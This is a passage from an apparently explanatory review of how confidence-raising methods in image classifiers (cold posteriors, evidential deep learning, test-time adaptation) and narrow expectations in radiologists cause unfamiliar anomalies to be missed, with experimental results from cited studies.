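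The effect of cooling on unfamiliar inputs can be calculated exactly for a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a quantity along with a standard deviation. Very wide neural networks behave like Gaussian processes before training. Adlam and colleagues show that a temperature of T leaves a Gaussian process's prediction unchanged and multiplies its variance by T at every input, however far that input is from the training data. Cooling is equivalent to assuming both that the labels are cleaner and that the underlying quantity varies less, but clean labels justify only the first assumption.

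Suppose a pump's true vibration varies with a standard deviation of 1, and the model assumes that its sensor has an error of 0.5. The designer knows that the sensor is ten times better than this and can either cool the whole posterior or correct the sensor error alone. The model's stated uncertainty would then be:

| | Near plentiful training data | Far from any training data |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.50 | 1.12 |
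| Cold posterior, T = 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Sensor error corrected to 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

If the monitor raises an alarm whenever its uncertainty exceeds 0.8, cooling the posterior removes the alarm for unfamiliar conditions, while correcting the sensor error does not. Uncertainty under the cold posterior is still higher for the unfamiliar input than for familiar ones, so a designer who knew about the change could lower the alarm threshold.

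No such exact result exists for classifiers. But a designer can cool only the likelihood and leave the prior over weights unchanged, which is closer to correcting the sensor error. *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* reports that this brings the same benefit. Also cooling the prior shrinks the weights that the training data leave undetermined. New features in an image should then influence the answer less, leaving the familiar features to decide it.

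Advocates of these methods do not claim that the belief holds for every input. Adlam and colleagues want confidence "in the vicinity of the training data", and *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* states that a model should not classify every possible input with high confidence. DirClip also acts directly only on the training images. But the network uses the same weights for every image, so raising confidence on the training images can also raise it on others.

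The main experiments in these three papers measure accuracy and likelihood on test images from the same collections as the training images, in one case with deliberately wrong labels added. They show that built-in confidence can improve predictions on familiar kinds of image, but they do not test whether it suppresses warnings about anomalies.

### Evidential deep learning

Other methods are meant to estimate how much evidence supports a single network's prediction. In *evidential deep learning*, the network outputs a Dirichlet distribution for each input, which describes a range of possible label probabilities. With two labels, the distribution has two parameters that work roughly like counts of past cases. The parameters (2, 2) and (50, 50) both predict 50% "normal", but the first suggests very little evidence and the second suggests a film that is truly ambiguous. The sum of the parameters,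 called the concentration, is supposed to be lower for unfamiliar inputs.

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, examined what the usual training losses ask for. A typical loss has one term for predicting the label well and another that keeps the output close to a starting distribution, with parameters α₀. A setting λ controls the strength of the second term. For an image with a known label, the loss is lowest when the network adds 1/λ to that label's parameter. If similar images carry different labels, the best output divides the same 1/λ among the labels according to how often each occurs. Writing η(x) for these frequencies at input x, the ideal output is

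Dir(α₀ + η(x)/λ)

Since the frequencies add up to one, the concentration is always the sum of the α₀ values plus 1/λ. The designer chooses both. With the common choice α₀ = (1, 1), the ideal outputs for a clear film and an ambiguous one are:

| Film | True frequencies (normal, abnormal) | Output at λ = 0.01 | Output at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 99%, 1% | (100, 2), total 102 | (10.9, 1.1), total 12 |
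| Ambiguous | 50%, 50% | (51, 51), total 102 | (6, 6), total 12 |

The totals would be the same after a thousand training films or a million, so they don't measure how much evidence the network was trained on. Shen and colleagues found much the same in practice when they trained networks on larger and larger samples. Accuracy rose, but the networks' supposed epistemic uncertainty hardly changed. The setting also affects the prediction. The probability of "normal" for the same clear film is 98% in one column and 91% in the other.

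The formula assumes a network flexible enough to represent the ideal output, unlimited data, and training that finds the best possible solution. It covers several of the best-known losses, but not all. A loss based on squared error also leads to a fixed target, though not to this simple formula. Some methods also add a term that favors low concentration on examples the designer has chosen as unfamiliar.

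Most importantly, the formula constrains the concentration only for inputs like those in the training data. The concentration may well drop for an image that lacks the familiar features, which is how these methods can still detect unfamiliar inputs, but an anomaly that shares those features will probably get the same total concentration as a healthy film.

The case for evidential deep learning rests largely on this practical success. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, who also criticize the methods, point out in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) that detecting unfamiliar inputs needs only a relative measure. A score that is higher for strange images than for ordinary ones is enough, even if its size means nothing. Shen and colleagues likewise accept the methods as efficient detectors, and in their tests a smaller λ, which requires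 more confidence on the training images, improved detection. They agree with an earlier critique by Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman that the uncertainty never vanishes, but they found an error in its proofs.

A relative score may be enough for a hospital that reviews the strangest 5% of its films, but not for a rule such as "review any film on which the program has little evidence", because the designer decided in advance how much evidence the program would report. Shen and colleagues propose training several networks on different random parts of the data and then teaching one network to reproduce their disagreement. This uncertainty does shrink as data accumulate, but the designer has to train the extra networks.

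### Priors that mark where to be uncertain

Designers can also use a prior to make a model less confident. In *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty*, Hafner, Tran and colleagues (2018) add random noise to each training input and train the model to give a wide range of answers for the noisy version. The designer chooses how much noise to add and how wide to make the range. The noisy inputs lie just outside the training data, and the researchers hypothesize that uncertainty there will spread to everything further away.

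In a small example with one input variable and training data in only two bands, the new prior prevented the overconfidence that ordinary networks showed outside those bands. In a second experiment, models predicted flight delays from eight variables, starting with ten labelled flights and choosing which labels to obtain next. The prior reduced errors on later flights. When the model trained on all 700,000 flights, the prior made no real difference, with a typical error of 24.7 minutes with it and 24.6 without it.

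When data have only eight variables, adding random noise can produce examples across much of the space around them. An X-ray has many thousands of pixels, and random noise makes it grainy but does not change the bone as Paget's disease does. A model could learn to assign low confidence to every grainy film and still assign high confidence to the pelvis that Smarturgences labeled normal. Hafner and colleagues did not test images, and they suggest that images would need a different kind of noise.

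A more general method lets the designer supply the examples. *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Rudner, Chen and colleagues, 2022) places the prior on the network's outputs instead of its weights, so a designer can directly specify uncertainty away from the training data. In theory, training should penalise the largest departure from this prior over every possible set of inputs. Checking them all is impossible, so the method draws a few sets of "context points" from a distribution the designer chooses and penalises the largest departure among those.

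*Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction of Clinical Deterioration using Multimodal Data* (Lechuga López, Rudner and Shamout, 2026) applies a related method to intensive care. The model uses a patient's records from the first 48 hours and a chest X-ray to predict death in hospital. The researchers trained it on 4,485 cases and trained it to be uncertain on two kinds of context example. The first kind was corrupted copies of the training cases, with X-rays flipped, blurred or inverted and records made noisy, cut short or reversed in time. The second was 862 real cases in which the record and the X-ray seemed to match poorly, according to a separate model.

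To test whether the resulting uncertainty was useful, they discarded the least certain predictions, from none up to 99% of them, and averaged the AUROC over what remained:

| Context examples | AUROC, all patients | Average AUROC after discarding uncertain cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.820 | 0.711 |
| Poorly matched cases | 0.821 | 0.749 |
| Corrupted copies | 0.832 | 0.841 |
| Both | 0.835 | 0.857 |

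Without context examples, the model was worse at ranking the patients it was most confident about than at ranking patients in general. Adding corrupted copies reversed this, while adding only poorly matched cases narrowed the gap. The choice of examples mattered far more for the second column than for the first. A designer who thought only of poorly matched cases would have gained about a quarter as much as one who used both kinds. The gain also depended on the data. When the model had only X-rays, the average was 0.567 with the prior and 0.569 for an ordinary network without it.

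These results come from patients in the same data collection as the training cases, so they show that the model sorts familiar cases better but do not test it on a new disease. Some protection against new conditions could still arise by luck. For example, a chest X-ray flipped left to right resembles one from a person whose heart is on the right side, a rare condition, so the model may be less confident about such a patient, but none of the corruptions resembles Paget's disease.

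This dependence on the designer's choice arises because the loss is an average over training cases and context examples, so an input in neither group contributes nothing. Two networks that agree on all the training cases and context examples have the same loss, even if one is 99% confident that an unforeseen anomaly is normal and the other is only 60% confident. Which network training produces depends on the prior on the weights and the details of training, since the designer has given no instruction about that anomaly.

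Adding more context examples helps only if the network can distinguish them from normal cases. Suppose a designer foresees an anomaly that the network cannot tell from a healthy film, and adds examples of it to the context set with a target of 50% "normal". If the designer gives these examples the same total weight as the training cases, the loss is lowest when the network predicts 75% "normal" for both. With one tenth of the weight, the best prediction is about 95%. In either case the anomaly and the healthy films get the same confidence, so any threshold that flags the anomaly also flags the healthy films.

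## Experiments with radiologists and other human searchers

Researchers can change what a person expects more easily than they can change what a neural network has learned. They give radiologists different instructions or a different mix of scans, then count the missed abnormalities. The most useful experiments involve abnormalities that are obvious to anyone looking for them, so a poor image cannot explain a miss.

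### Searching for one thing and missing another

For *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search five chest CT scans for lung nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. In the last scan, the researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists (83%) did not see it, although eye tracking showed that most of them had looked straight at it. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something visible but unexpected while concentrating on something else.

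A gorilla is a poor stand-in for a disease because radiologists never have to report gorillas. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) also points out that the experiment's report did not specify which answers counted as noticing the gorilla.

*The invisible breast cancer* (Williams, Carrigan and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment that used abnormalities that matter to patients. Fifty radiologists, about half of them still in training, each read a practice scan and six others, marking lung nodules of 3 mm or more. The last scan also showed enlarged lymph nodes and a 9.1 cm breast mass, which appeared on 17 of the 66 slices. The researchers then asked whether this scan had shown signs of breast cancer or of enlarged lymph nodes. Thirty-three of the radiologists (66%) missed the mass and 15 (30%) missed the lymph nodes.

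The true miss rate for the mass may be slightly higher. Two of the 17 radiologists who said yes when asked directly about breast cancer had also said they noticed no other medically relevant finding, so the question may have prompted them to guess.

Experience did not help the radiologists find the mass. Those who missed it averaged 12.1 years of experience, compared with 12.8 for those who found it, and specialists in chest imaging did no better than the rest. Evidence from other fields is mixed. Hults and colleagues describe a simulated traffic stop in which 58% of police trainees but 33% of experienced officers missed a gun on the dashboard, while *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* (2023) reports that expertise can increase inattentional blindness.

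Position seems to have mattered more than size. The lymph nodes were inside the chest wall, where the radiologists were looking for nodules, and the mass was outside it. Williams and colleagues suggest that people pay less attention to areas outside the organ they are examining. The instruction had in effect marked the breast as irrelevant, so the mass's size did little to make it noticeable.

The task also let the radiologists report only nodules until they had finished the last scan. Smarturgences could similarly report only its seven types of finding. But the radiologists were questioned after the last scan and could then mention the mass if they had noticed it, which most did not.

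### A broader instruction as a remedy

Williams and colleagues showed the same scan, along with a normal one, to 30 other radiologists. This time they asked which of these were present: lung nodules, a breast mass, enlarged lymph nodes, pneumonia, a blood clot in the lung, or no major findings.

| Abnormality | Missed when searching for nodules | Missed when given the list |
|---|---|---|
| Breast mass | 33 of 50 (66%) | 1 of 30 (3%) |
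| Enlarged lymph nodes | 15 of 50 (30%) | 3 of 30 (10%) |

Nobody reported either abnormality on the normal scan, so the list did not simply encourage people to say yes to both. However, 14 of the 30 ticked pneumonia on the abnormal scan, although the researchers had not counted it among that scan's abnormalities. The list may have caused some false alarms.

These results are strong evidence that radiologists could see the mass, but weaker evidence that the list is a remedy. The second group worked online, read two scans instead of seven, and had not searched several scans for nodules beforehand. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two instructions. The difference for the lymph nodes is also uncertain, because a gap that large would arise by chance about 5% of the time.

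Hults and colleagues describe a study with a similar result, which used brain MRI scans of 60 patients with known lesions. Neuroradiologists doing routine readings missed the lesions in 21 patients, or 35%. Two radiologists told to look for that kind of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 patients, missing about 7.5%. The instruction may also have led them to expect more lesions, which could account for part of the improvement.

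A list can help only with findings that somebody thought to include. A list for pelvic X-rays might leave out Paget's disease, as Milvue did.

Asking radiologists to report anything that worries them avoids this problem. In another experiment that Hults and colleagues review, researchers told radiologists that patients were donating either a liver or a kidney, and asked them to report any area of concern on the patients' abdominal scans. The radiologists searched the donated organ more thoroughly but were no better at finding abnormalities in it than in the other organ. Overall, they found only 44% of the abnormalities.

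An expectation about which organ mattered therefore did no measurable harm in that experiment. The open instruction may explain this, but the researchers did not compare it with a narrow one. The radiologists also saw several abnormal scans, which may have taught them to look beyond the donated organ.

Narrow expectations also have benefits. Williams and colleagues warn against withholding a patient's history from radiologists, because a large body of research shows that it helps them find relevant abnormalities. Omissions from a radiologist's report are also not always mistakes. In one study of CT scans, only about a quarter of the original reports mentioned that the patient had an extra rib. Some of the radiologists who didn't mention the rib may have seen it and left it out because it was harmless.

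### After the first finding

Radiologists have long worried that finding one abnormality makes them miss another. They called this *satisfaction of search*, on the theory that a reader who has found something feels satisfied and stops looking. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019) describes a version of this theory in which stopping is reasonable, because experience has taught the reader that more searching is unlikely to find anything else. Another theory is that keeping the first finding in mind uses up memory that the search needs.

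In later experiments, Berbaum and colleagues, who did much of the early work, found that detecting one lung nodule changed how willing people were to report others but did not make them worse at detecting them. This looks more like a shift in the reader's criterion for reporting a nodule than an early end to the search.

Early stopping does not clearly explain the missed breast mass either. The radiologists who missed it spent an average of 121 seconds on the scan and covered 44% of it with their gaze, compared with 145 seconds and 49% for those who found it. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. Williams and colleagues also distinguish this kind of miss from satisfaction of search, which usually concerns a second example of something the reader is looking for, such as another nodule. The breast mass was an incidental finding, meaning that it was medically relevant but the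 radiologists were not looking for it.

Rubtsova and Gorbunova (2022), in *The Manifestation of Incidental Findings in Different Experimental Visual Search Paradigms*, tried to separate these effects using pictures of food. None of the participants were radiologists, and the first experiment's analysis included only 14 people. Participants memorised a short shopping list that could include specific items and whole categories, such as vegetables, and searched for them among other pictures. The categories represented incidental findings, because a radiologist knows only loosely what an unexpected abnormality will look like.

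People found specific items more often than items they knew only by category. But finding a specific item did not make them more likely to miss a category item in the same display, so there was no sign of satisfaction of search. A second experiment with typical and unusual targets gave similar results. Rubtsova and Gorbunova conclude that rarity may be the crucial factor in incidental findings. Their first experiment cannot establish this, because specific items appeared in 60% of displays and category items in only 18%, so either the vague description or the rarity could have caused the extra misses.

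Eye tracking can show at what point a search goes wrong. Kundel and Nodine, two pioneers of the method, recorded radiologists searching chest X-rays for nodules and sorted the misses by how long the radiologist had looked at the nodule:

| What the eyes did | Share of misses | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Never looked at the nodule | 30% | Search failed |
| Looked for less than 0.6 seconds | 25% | The reader did not recognise it |
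| Looked for longer | 45% | The reader examined it but decided against reporting it |

The reader's eyes had therefore reached the nodule in about 70% of misses. Making radiologists look everywhere would not prevent those errors and would waste time. In *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, Wu and Wolfe (2019) compare a radiologist to someone searching a kitchen for a pepper grinder, who sensibly does not check the floor. Experts tend to look at less of an image than beginners. In one study, radiologists searched only about 26% of the lung tissue, but that part contained 75% of the nodules.

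A more promising remedy is software that can flag a spot the radiologist examined for a long time but did not mark, and prompt a second look. The warning is then based on gaze rather than on the radiologist's answer, which expectations have influenced. Wu and Wolfe report that this kind of feedback helped radiologists in one experiment, though feedback about gaze was less useful in other settings.

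### How rarity affects the search

People also form expectations from how often they find something. In a laboratory experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people without medical training searched images for targets. They missed 7% of the targets when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

This was a large increase, but smaller than it would have been if the participants had only tried to minimise errors. Suppose that someone misses 7% of targets and wrongly flags 7% of other images when half the images contain a target. Under the signal detection model described earlier, that person would make the fewest errors by missing about 23% of targets at 10% prevalence and 53% at 1%.

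When targets are rare, people seem to demand more evidence before they report one and to give up the search sooner. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, cites eye-tracking work in which people searching for rare targets made fewer eye movements and more often failed to look at the target.

Evans and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens in a hospital. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the routine work of 14 breast radiologists. This raised the share of cancers from about 0.3% to about 1%, too little for anyone to notice. Later, six of the same radiologists read all 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer, in a single laboratory session.

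| | Cancers missed | Normal cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Routine screening, about 1% cancers | 30% | 20% |
| Laboratory, 50% cancers | 12% | 27% |

The cancers that radiologists had missed in the clinic could be seen. In the laboratory, all six readers found seven of the 15, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in ways other than the rarity of cancer. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient's treatment depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made the radiologists less motivated, so it is unlikely to explain why they found more cancers.

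Caution alone doesn't seem to explain the error rates. The signal detection model predicts that if readers with the clinic's error rates had only become more willing to raise an alarm, until they flagged 27% of the normal cases, they would still have missed about 23% of the cancers. They actually missed 12%, so they also seem to have been better at telling cancers from normal tissue. This calculation is rough because it pools several readers and uses only 50 cancers. A laboratory study by Gur and colleagues found that prevalence changed radiologists' confidence ratings without changing their AUROC, so some of the gap between the clinic and the laboratory may come from the setting, such as interruptions or tiredness during ordinary work.

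A second reader is one tested remedy. Kunar describes an experiment in which pairs of observers searched the same mammograms and missed fewer targets than people working alone. Pairs who worked together in one room became better at distinguishing targets from other tissue. When they worked separately, the benefit came from offsetting the excess caution about reporting targets that rarity causes. Evans and colleagues mention that showing people a burst of images with many targets before they search for rare ones has also worked in the laboratory.

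### What carries over to a program

The effect of a narrow task carries over fairly directly to programs. A program designed to report a fixed set of findings leaves out everything else, just as radiologists told to mark nodules mostly did not report a large breast mass. Low expectations should also affect programs, since the mathematical case for caution about rare anomalies does not depend on the searcher being human.

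The ways people fail are less likely to carry over to image classifiers. An ordinary classifier applies the same calculation to every part of every image and does not get tired. It also does not stop early unless designers build that in, as they did with RADE, where a small model decides the cases it is confident about. The misses that happened because a radiologist never looked at the nodule therefore have no close counterpart in an ordinary classifier.

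The closest parallel with classifiers is in the nodules that radiologists examined but decided not to report. A classifier may likewise have internal features that respond to an abnormality even though its final answer is "normal". Experiments on people cannot show how often this happens in classifiers.

The remedies differ too. Asking radiologists a new question was enough to change what they reported, because they already knew what a breast mass looks like. Milvue's developers would probably have needed both a new label for Paget's disease and labelled examples of it.

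### When a computer directs the search

Most hospitals that use such programs still have a person read the images, and the program can change what that person notices. Hults and colleagues describe an experiment in which 32 surgeons and trainees steered a camera through a model of a head. Seventeen used an ordinary display, and seven of them noticed a stray screw. The other 15, who saw outlines of important structures drawn over the picture, steered more accurately, but only one noticed the screw. Seven people with the ordinary display noticed that the optic nerve was out of place, while nobody with the outlines did.

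A later experiment did not find this effect. In it, 73 surgeons and trainees watched a video of an operation, with or without an overlay. About a quarter noticed a swab at the edge of the picture and about 90% noticed a suture in the centre, whichever version they saw. Their workload did make a difference. Only 8% of those who had to count the instruments' movements noticed the swab, compared with 47% of those who simply watched. The researchers suggest that the earlier overlay caused misses because it made the surgeons' task more demanding.

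*Computer-aided detection*, or CAD, marks suspicious areas on an image for a person to check. In experiments with people who had no medical training, Kunar and colleagues found that correct marks helped participants find cancers in mammograms. But when the software marked the wrong place or nothing at all, participants missed more cancers than they did without it. There is less evidence from radiologists. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) cites a study in which eight radiologists detected fewer abnormalities in unmarked areas, and evidence that more experienced radiologists rely less on the marks.

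A cancer that the program fails to mark is the case most like a system confidently missing an anomaly. The program gives no warning, and the person who is supposed to catch its mistakes becomes less likely to do so.

Some of this reliance is reasonable, as Kunar's 2022 experiments show. Each person saw 1,000 mammograms, and the researchers had inserted a cancer into 100 of them. The simulated software marked 60 of the cancers correctly, marked the wrong place on 20 images with a cancer, and left 20 unmarked. It also marked 225 of the 900 normal images. Of the 695 unmarked images, only 20 contained a cancer, so the absence of a mark lowered the chance of cancer from 10% to about 3%. Someone who knew these figures would be right to demand more evidence before reporting a cancer on an unmarked image, but would then miss more of those 20 cancers.

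Kunar tested whether people would do better if they searched each image before seeing any marks. In the first experiment, they could choose to see the marks afterwards, and did so on only 34% of the images. They missed 32% of the cancers, compared with 26% when the marks appeared from the start, but false alarms fell from 30% to 17%.

In the second experiment, everyone searched before seeing the marks. They missed 21% of the cancers, compared with 29% when the marks appeared from the start, and did not raise more false alarms. American rules for CAD already require radiologists to work in this order.

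The improvement came from images on which the software had marked the wrong place, and it may not be entirely real. Participants had to say only whether a cancer was present, not where, so someone who missed the real cancer but mistook the marked area for one would have been counted as correct. Participants spent about half a second on the second look, compared with 1.3 seconds on the first, which suggests that they were not searching the image again. Kunar recommends that future experiments ask people to point to the cancer.

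Kunar and Watson tried warning people about the software instead. All 120 participants in their three experiments lacked training in reading mammograms. Half read that the marks were helpful and half read about their drawbacks. A mild warning said that the marks could cause people to miss a cancer if used incorrectly. A much stronger one said that the marks were often wrong and told people to ignore them. The table shows how each remedy affected the number of cancers missed:

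| Change tested | Correct mark | Mark in the wrong place | No mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching before seeing the marks | More misses (11%, up from 6%) | Fewer misses | No clear change |
| Mild warning, cancer on 25% of images and benign growths on another 25% | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Strong warning, cancer on 50% of images | No clear change | Fewer misses | No clear change |
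| Strong warning, cancer on 10% of images | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

None of the changes clearly helped people find cancers on unmarked images, perhaps because a warning about misleading marks gives people little reason to search an unmarked image more carefully. Searching first would also nearly double the number of missed cancers if the software marked every cancer correctly.

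The evidence for the strong warning is also modest. The reduction in misses was only just statistically significant, and the comparison group had read praise for the software, which may have made them rely on it more than usual. The strong warning more clearly reduced false alarms on normal images with a mark, both when cancers were common and when they were rarer.

The marks sometimes affected how people judged a growth as well as whether they found it. In the experiment with the mild warning, participants also had to say whether each growth was cancerous or benign. They were more likely to call a cancer benign when the software had marked a different spot. Kunar's group has seen this in some of its experiments but not all.

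Marks drawn on an image attract attention, which might explain why people find them so hard to ignore. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, therefore replaced them with a written message beside the mammogram. The 152 participants were again not experts. Each looked at 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained a cancer, and the message was right on two thirds of them. Four groups saw different versions:

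| Software suspects cancer | Software does not suspect cancer |
|---|---|
| "Cancer Present" | No message |
| "Cancer Likely" | No message |
| "Cancer Present" | "Cancer Absent" |
| "Cancer Likely" | "Cancer Not Likely" |

People still relied too much on the software, so eye-catching marks cannot be the whole explanation. They missed fewer cancers when the message was definite and appeared only when the software detected cancer. Patterson and Kunar had expected that telling people explicitly that cancer was absent would discourage them from searching thoroughly. If the result holds for radiologists, a program that shows nothing when it finds nothing would do less harm than one that labels the film "normal", as Smarturgences did with the pelvis X-ray.

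## Experiments with image classifiers and log anomaly detectors

Researchers can run the same classifier on the same images with and without a push towards confidence, and compare what it misses. Any difference comes from the push. Many studies of overconfidence instead collect a finished program's mistakes and measure how confident it was about them. This can show that confident misses are common, but not that the designers' choices caused them.

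### Making a classifier more confident on new images

Some of the clearest experiments concern *test-time adaptation*, in which a classifier adjusts itself as unlabelled pictures arrive. Some designers use it because a classifier trained on clear photographs makes more mistakes when pictures contain snow, blur or camera noise, and labelling new pictures takes time. In the usual method, *entropy minimisation*, the classifier slightly changes some of its settings after each batch to lower the entropy of its predictions, making them more confident. Zhang, Bian and colleagues (2024), in *COME*, trace the idea to the observation that classifiers are right more often when they are confident.

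The method assumes that every new picture fits one of the known labels and that the label the classifier currently ranks highest is probably right.

Tent, a widely used version from 2021, recalculates the averages the network uses to normalise its internal signals, then adjusts some scaling factors to lower the entropy. A simpler method only recalculates the averages, so comparing the two shows the effect of making the network more confident.

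Lee, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation Utilizing the Wisdom of Crowds in Entropy Minimization*, tried both methods on CIFAR-10 photographs with 15 kinds of corruption. In some runs they mixed in corrupted photographs of house numbers, which fit none of the ten labels. The table gives the error rates on the pictures that did fit a label:

| | Known kinds only, 1 round | With house numbers, 1 round | Known kinds only, 50 rounds | With house numbers, 50 rounds |
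|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.3% | 18.3% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| New averages only | 14.5% | 15.7% | 14.5% | 15.7% |
| Tent | 12.6% | 27.8% | 45.8% | 85.2% |

Tent worked best when it ran briefly and every picture fitted a label. With house numbers in the stream, it was already doing worse after one round than with no adaptation. After 50 rounds, its error rate was close to the 90% expected from guessing. It had also deteriorated badly without any house numbers, so unknown images are only part of the problem.

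These figures do not show whether the classifier could still recognise a house number as unfamiliar. Gao, Zhang and Liu (2024), in *Unified Entropy Optimization for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, measured this with a score computed from the classifier's outputs. Half of the pictures in each batch were house numbers. The last column uses a threshold that accepts 95% of the pictures of known kinds:

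| | Accuracy on known kinds | AUROC for detecting house numbers | House numbers accepted as known |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 81.7% | 0.779 | 79% |
| New averages only | 84.2% | 0.804 | 77% |
| Tent | 79.4% | 0.654 | 96% |

A score unrelated to familiarity would accept 95% of the house numbers, so Tent left no useful warning at this threshold. With Tiny ImageNet, which has more kinds of object, the AUROC fell from 0.611 with new averages to 0.498 with Tent, no better than guessing. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 labels, it fell from 0.725 to 0.650 but stayed above the unadapted network's 0.606.

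This is direct evidence that pushing a system towards confidence can remove warnings. But real anomalies rarely make up half of a system's inputs. Gao and colleagues also varied the share of unknown pictures on CIFAR-100, using a measure that combines classification and detection. Tent scored about five points below the simpler method when there were equal numbers of known and unknown pictures, and about two points below when there was one unknown picture for every five known ones. The harm might be smaller still if only one input in a thousand were an anomaly, but the experiment did not test this.

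It would not necessarily disappear, because training on familiar pictures can also raise confidence on others. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) explain how in *Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*. A network turns each image into a list of features, which can be pictured as an arrow. The network's score for a label depends on the arrow's length and on how closely the arrow points in that label's direction. Entropy minimisation could turn the arrow towards the right label, but it mostly makes the arrow longer. Doubling the length doubles every score, which has the same effect as halving the temperature. When Zhao and colleagues applied entropy minimisation only to pictures that seemed familiar, the arrows grew longer for all inputs.

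If every arrow grew by the same factor, the order of the images would stay much the same and the AUROC would hardly change. Gao and colleagues measured a large fall, which suggests that Tent also damaged the order. Zhang and colleagues saw something similar when they adapted a network to noisy pictures from ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 labels. Afterwards, the network was almost equally confident about pictures it classified correctly, pictures it got wrong and pictures of unknown kinds.

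The practical harm in their experiments was modest, however. On average across five collections of unknown images, Tent raised accuracy from 64% to 68%, while the share of misclassified or unknown images that confidence failed to separate from correctly classified ones rose from 67% to 69%. A designer might reasonably accept that trade-off.

### Filters and other repairs

An obvious fix is to exclude unknown images from the adaptation. Lee and colleagues illustrate why with a driving system that labels every part of a street scene. Its training labels did not include guardrails or garbage trucks, and during adaptation it labelled both as road.

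Their filter compares the adapted network with the original. Entropy minimisation tries to raise the confidence of every prediction, but all the images share the same weights, so each one also affects the predictions for the others. Correct predictions tend to pull the weights in similar directions, while wrong ones pull in different directions and often lose confidence. The filter therefore discards any image whose original label has lost confidence. After 50 rounds of Tent, this change in confidence separated right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.583 for confidence itself. The filter reduced the error rate from 85.2% to 15.8%.

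Restoring a classifier's accuracy does not always restore its ability to detect anomalies. When Gao and colleagues tested this method on CIFAR-10 and house numbers, it classified 84.4% of the known pictures correctly, but its AUROC for detecting house numbers was 0.727, still below the unadapted network's 0.779.

Gao and colleagues built a different filter, which uses the original network to check how closely each image's features match those typical of a known label. When they applied Tent only to images that passed, the AUROC rose from 0.654 to 0.818, slightly higher than with new averages alone. Removing the push towards confidence on suspected unknowns removed the harm, which strengthens the case that the push caused it. They then raised the entropy of the suspected unknowns as well, training the network to spread its probability evenly over the labels for those images. This increased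 the AUROC to 0.923 and cut the share of house numbers accepted as known to 37%.

That last gain may not carry over to rare or varied anomalies. The network was trained and tested on the same stream, in which half the pictures were house numbers. On Tiny ImageNet, where the unknown pictures were more varied, the complete repair reached an AUROC of 0.639, not much better than the 0.611 for new averages alone.

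Filters also make mistakes. In a test with textures as the unknown images, *Stabilizing Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation via Primary-Auxiliary Filtering and Knowledge-Integrated Prediction* (2025) found that Gao and colleagues' filter wrongly treated more than half of the known images as unknown. The adaptation therefore made the network less confident about images it should have recognised. Zhao and colleagues used the true answers to choose the best possible threshold for a filter based on entropy, but the filter still sorted only 76% of images correctly on CIFAR-10, 70% on CIFAR-100 and 60% on Tiny ImageNet.

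This repair is somewhat circular. A designer needs the filter because the classifier cannot reliably recognise unknown images, but the filter has to recognise them before the network adapts. An anomaly that closely resembles a known kind is likely to pass the filter, and the adaptation will then make the network more confident about it.

Instead of sorting the images, Zhang and colleagues' method, COME, gives the classifier an extra option, in effect "I do not know". It treats the exponential of each label's score as an amount of evidence, where 1 counts as no evidence. Suppose the amounts are 3 for "cat" and 1 for "dog". Softmax would turn these into 75% and 25%, while COME assigns 50% to "cat", nothing to "dog" and 50% to "I do not know". Lowering the entropy over these three options can move an uncertain image towards "I do not know" instead of towards a label.

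COME also removes the incentive to make all the scores larger in order to lower entropy. Zhang and colleagues prove that this limits confidence, and that the limit is lower for images on which the original network was more uncertain. But the proven limit barely restricts confidence when there are many labels. Even for an image on which the original network was maximally uncertain, the limit is 99.96% with ten labels and practically 100% with 1,000.

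But keeping the scores at their original size sets a much tighter limit. If the squares of 1,000 scores add up to 100, no label can get more than 96% of the probability, and if they add up to 49, the limit is 52%.

The experiments also suggest that limiting the size of the scores matters more than adding the extra option. In one comparison on corrupted ImageNet pictures, the extra option alone left accuracy at about 53%, while the limit on scores raised it to 61%. In tests that included the five collections of unknown images, confidence failed to separate 61% of wrong or unknown images when both parts were used, compared with 69% for Tent. Accuracy also rose from 68% to 71%, and it is rare for a change to improve both measures. The combined method offers little protection, though, if an anomaly already had a high score for a known label before adaptation began.

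### Being unsure of the label and being unfamiliar

Designers also use confidence to detect unfamiliar inputs when there is no adaptation. The simplest detector raises an alarm when the largest label probability falls below a threshold. Others use the entropy, the largest score before softmax, or a combination of all the scores called the energy. Designers often choose a threshold that lets 95% of familiar images through. When Li and colleagues tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet at this threshold, on average more than 60% of unfamiliar images also got through.

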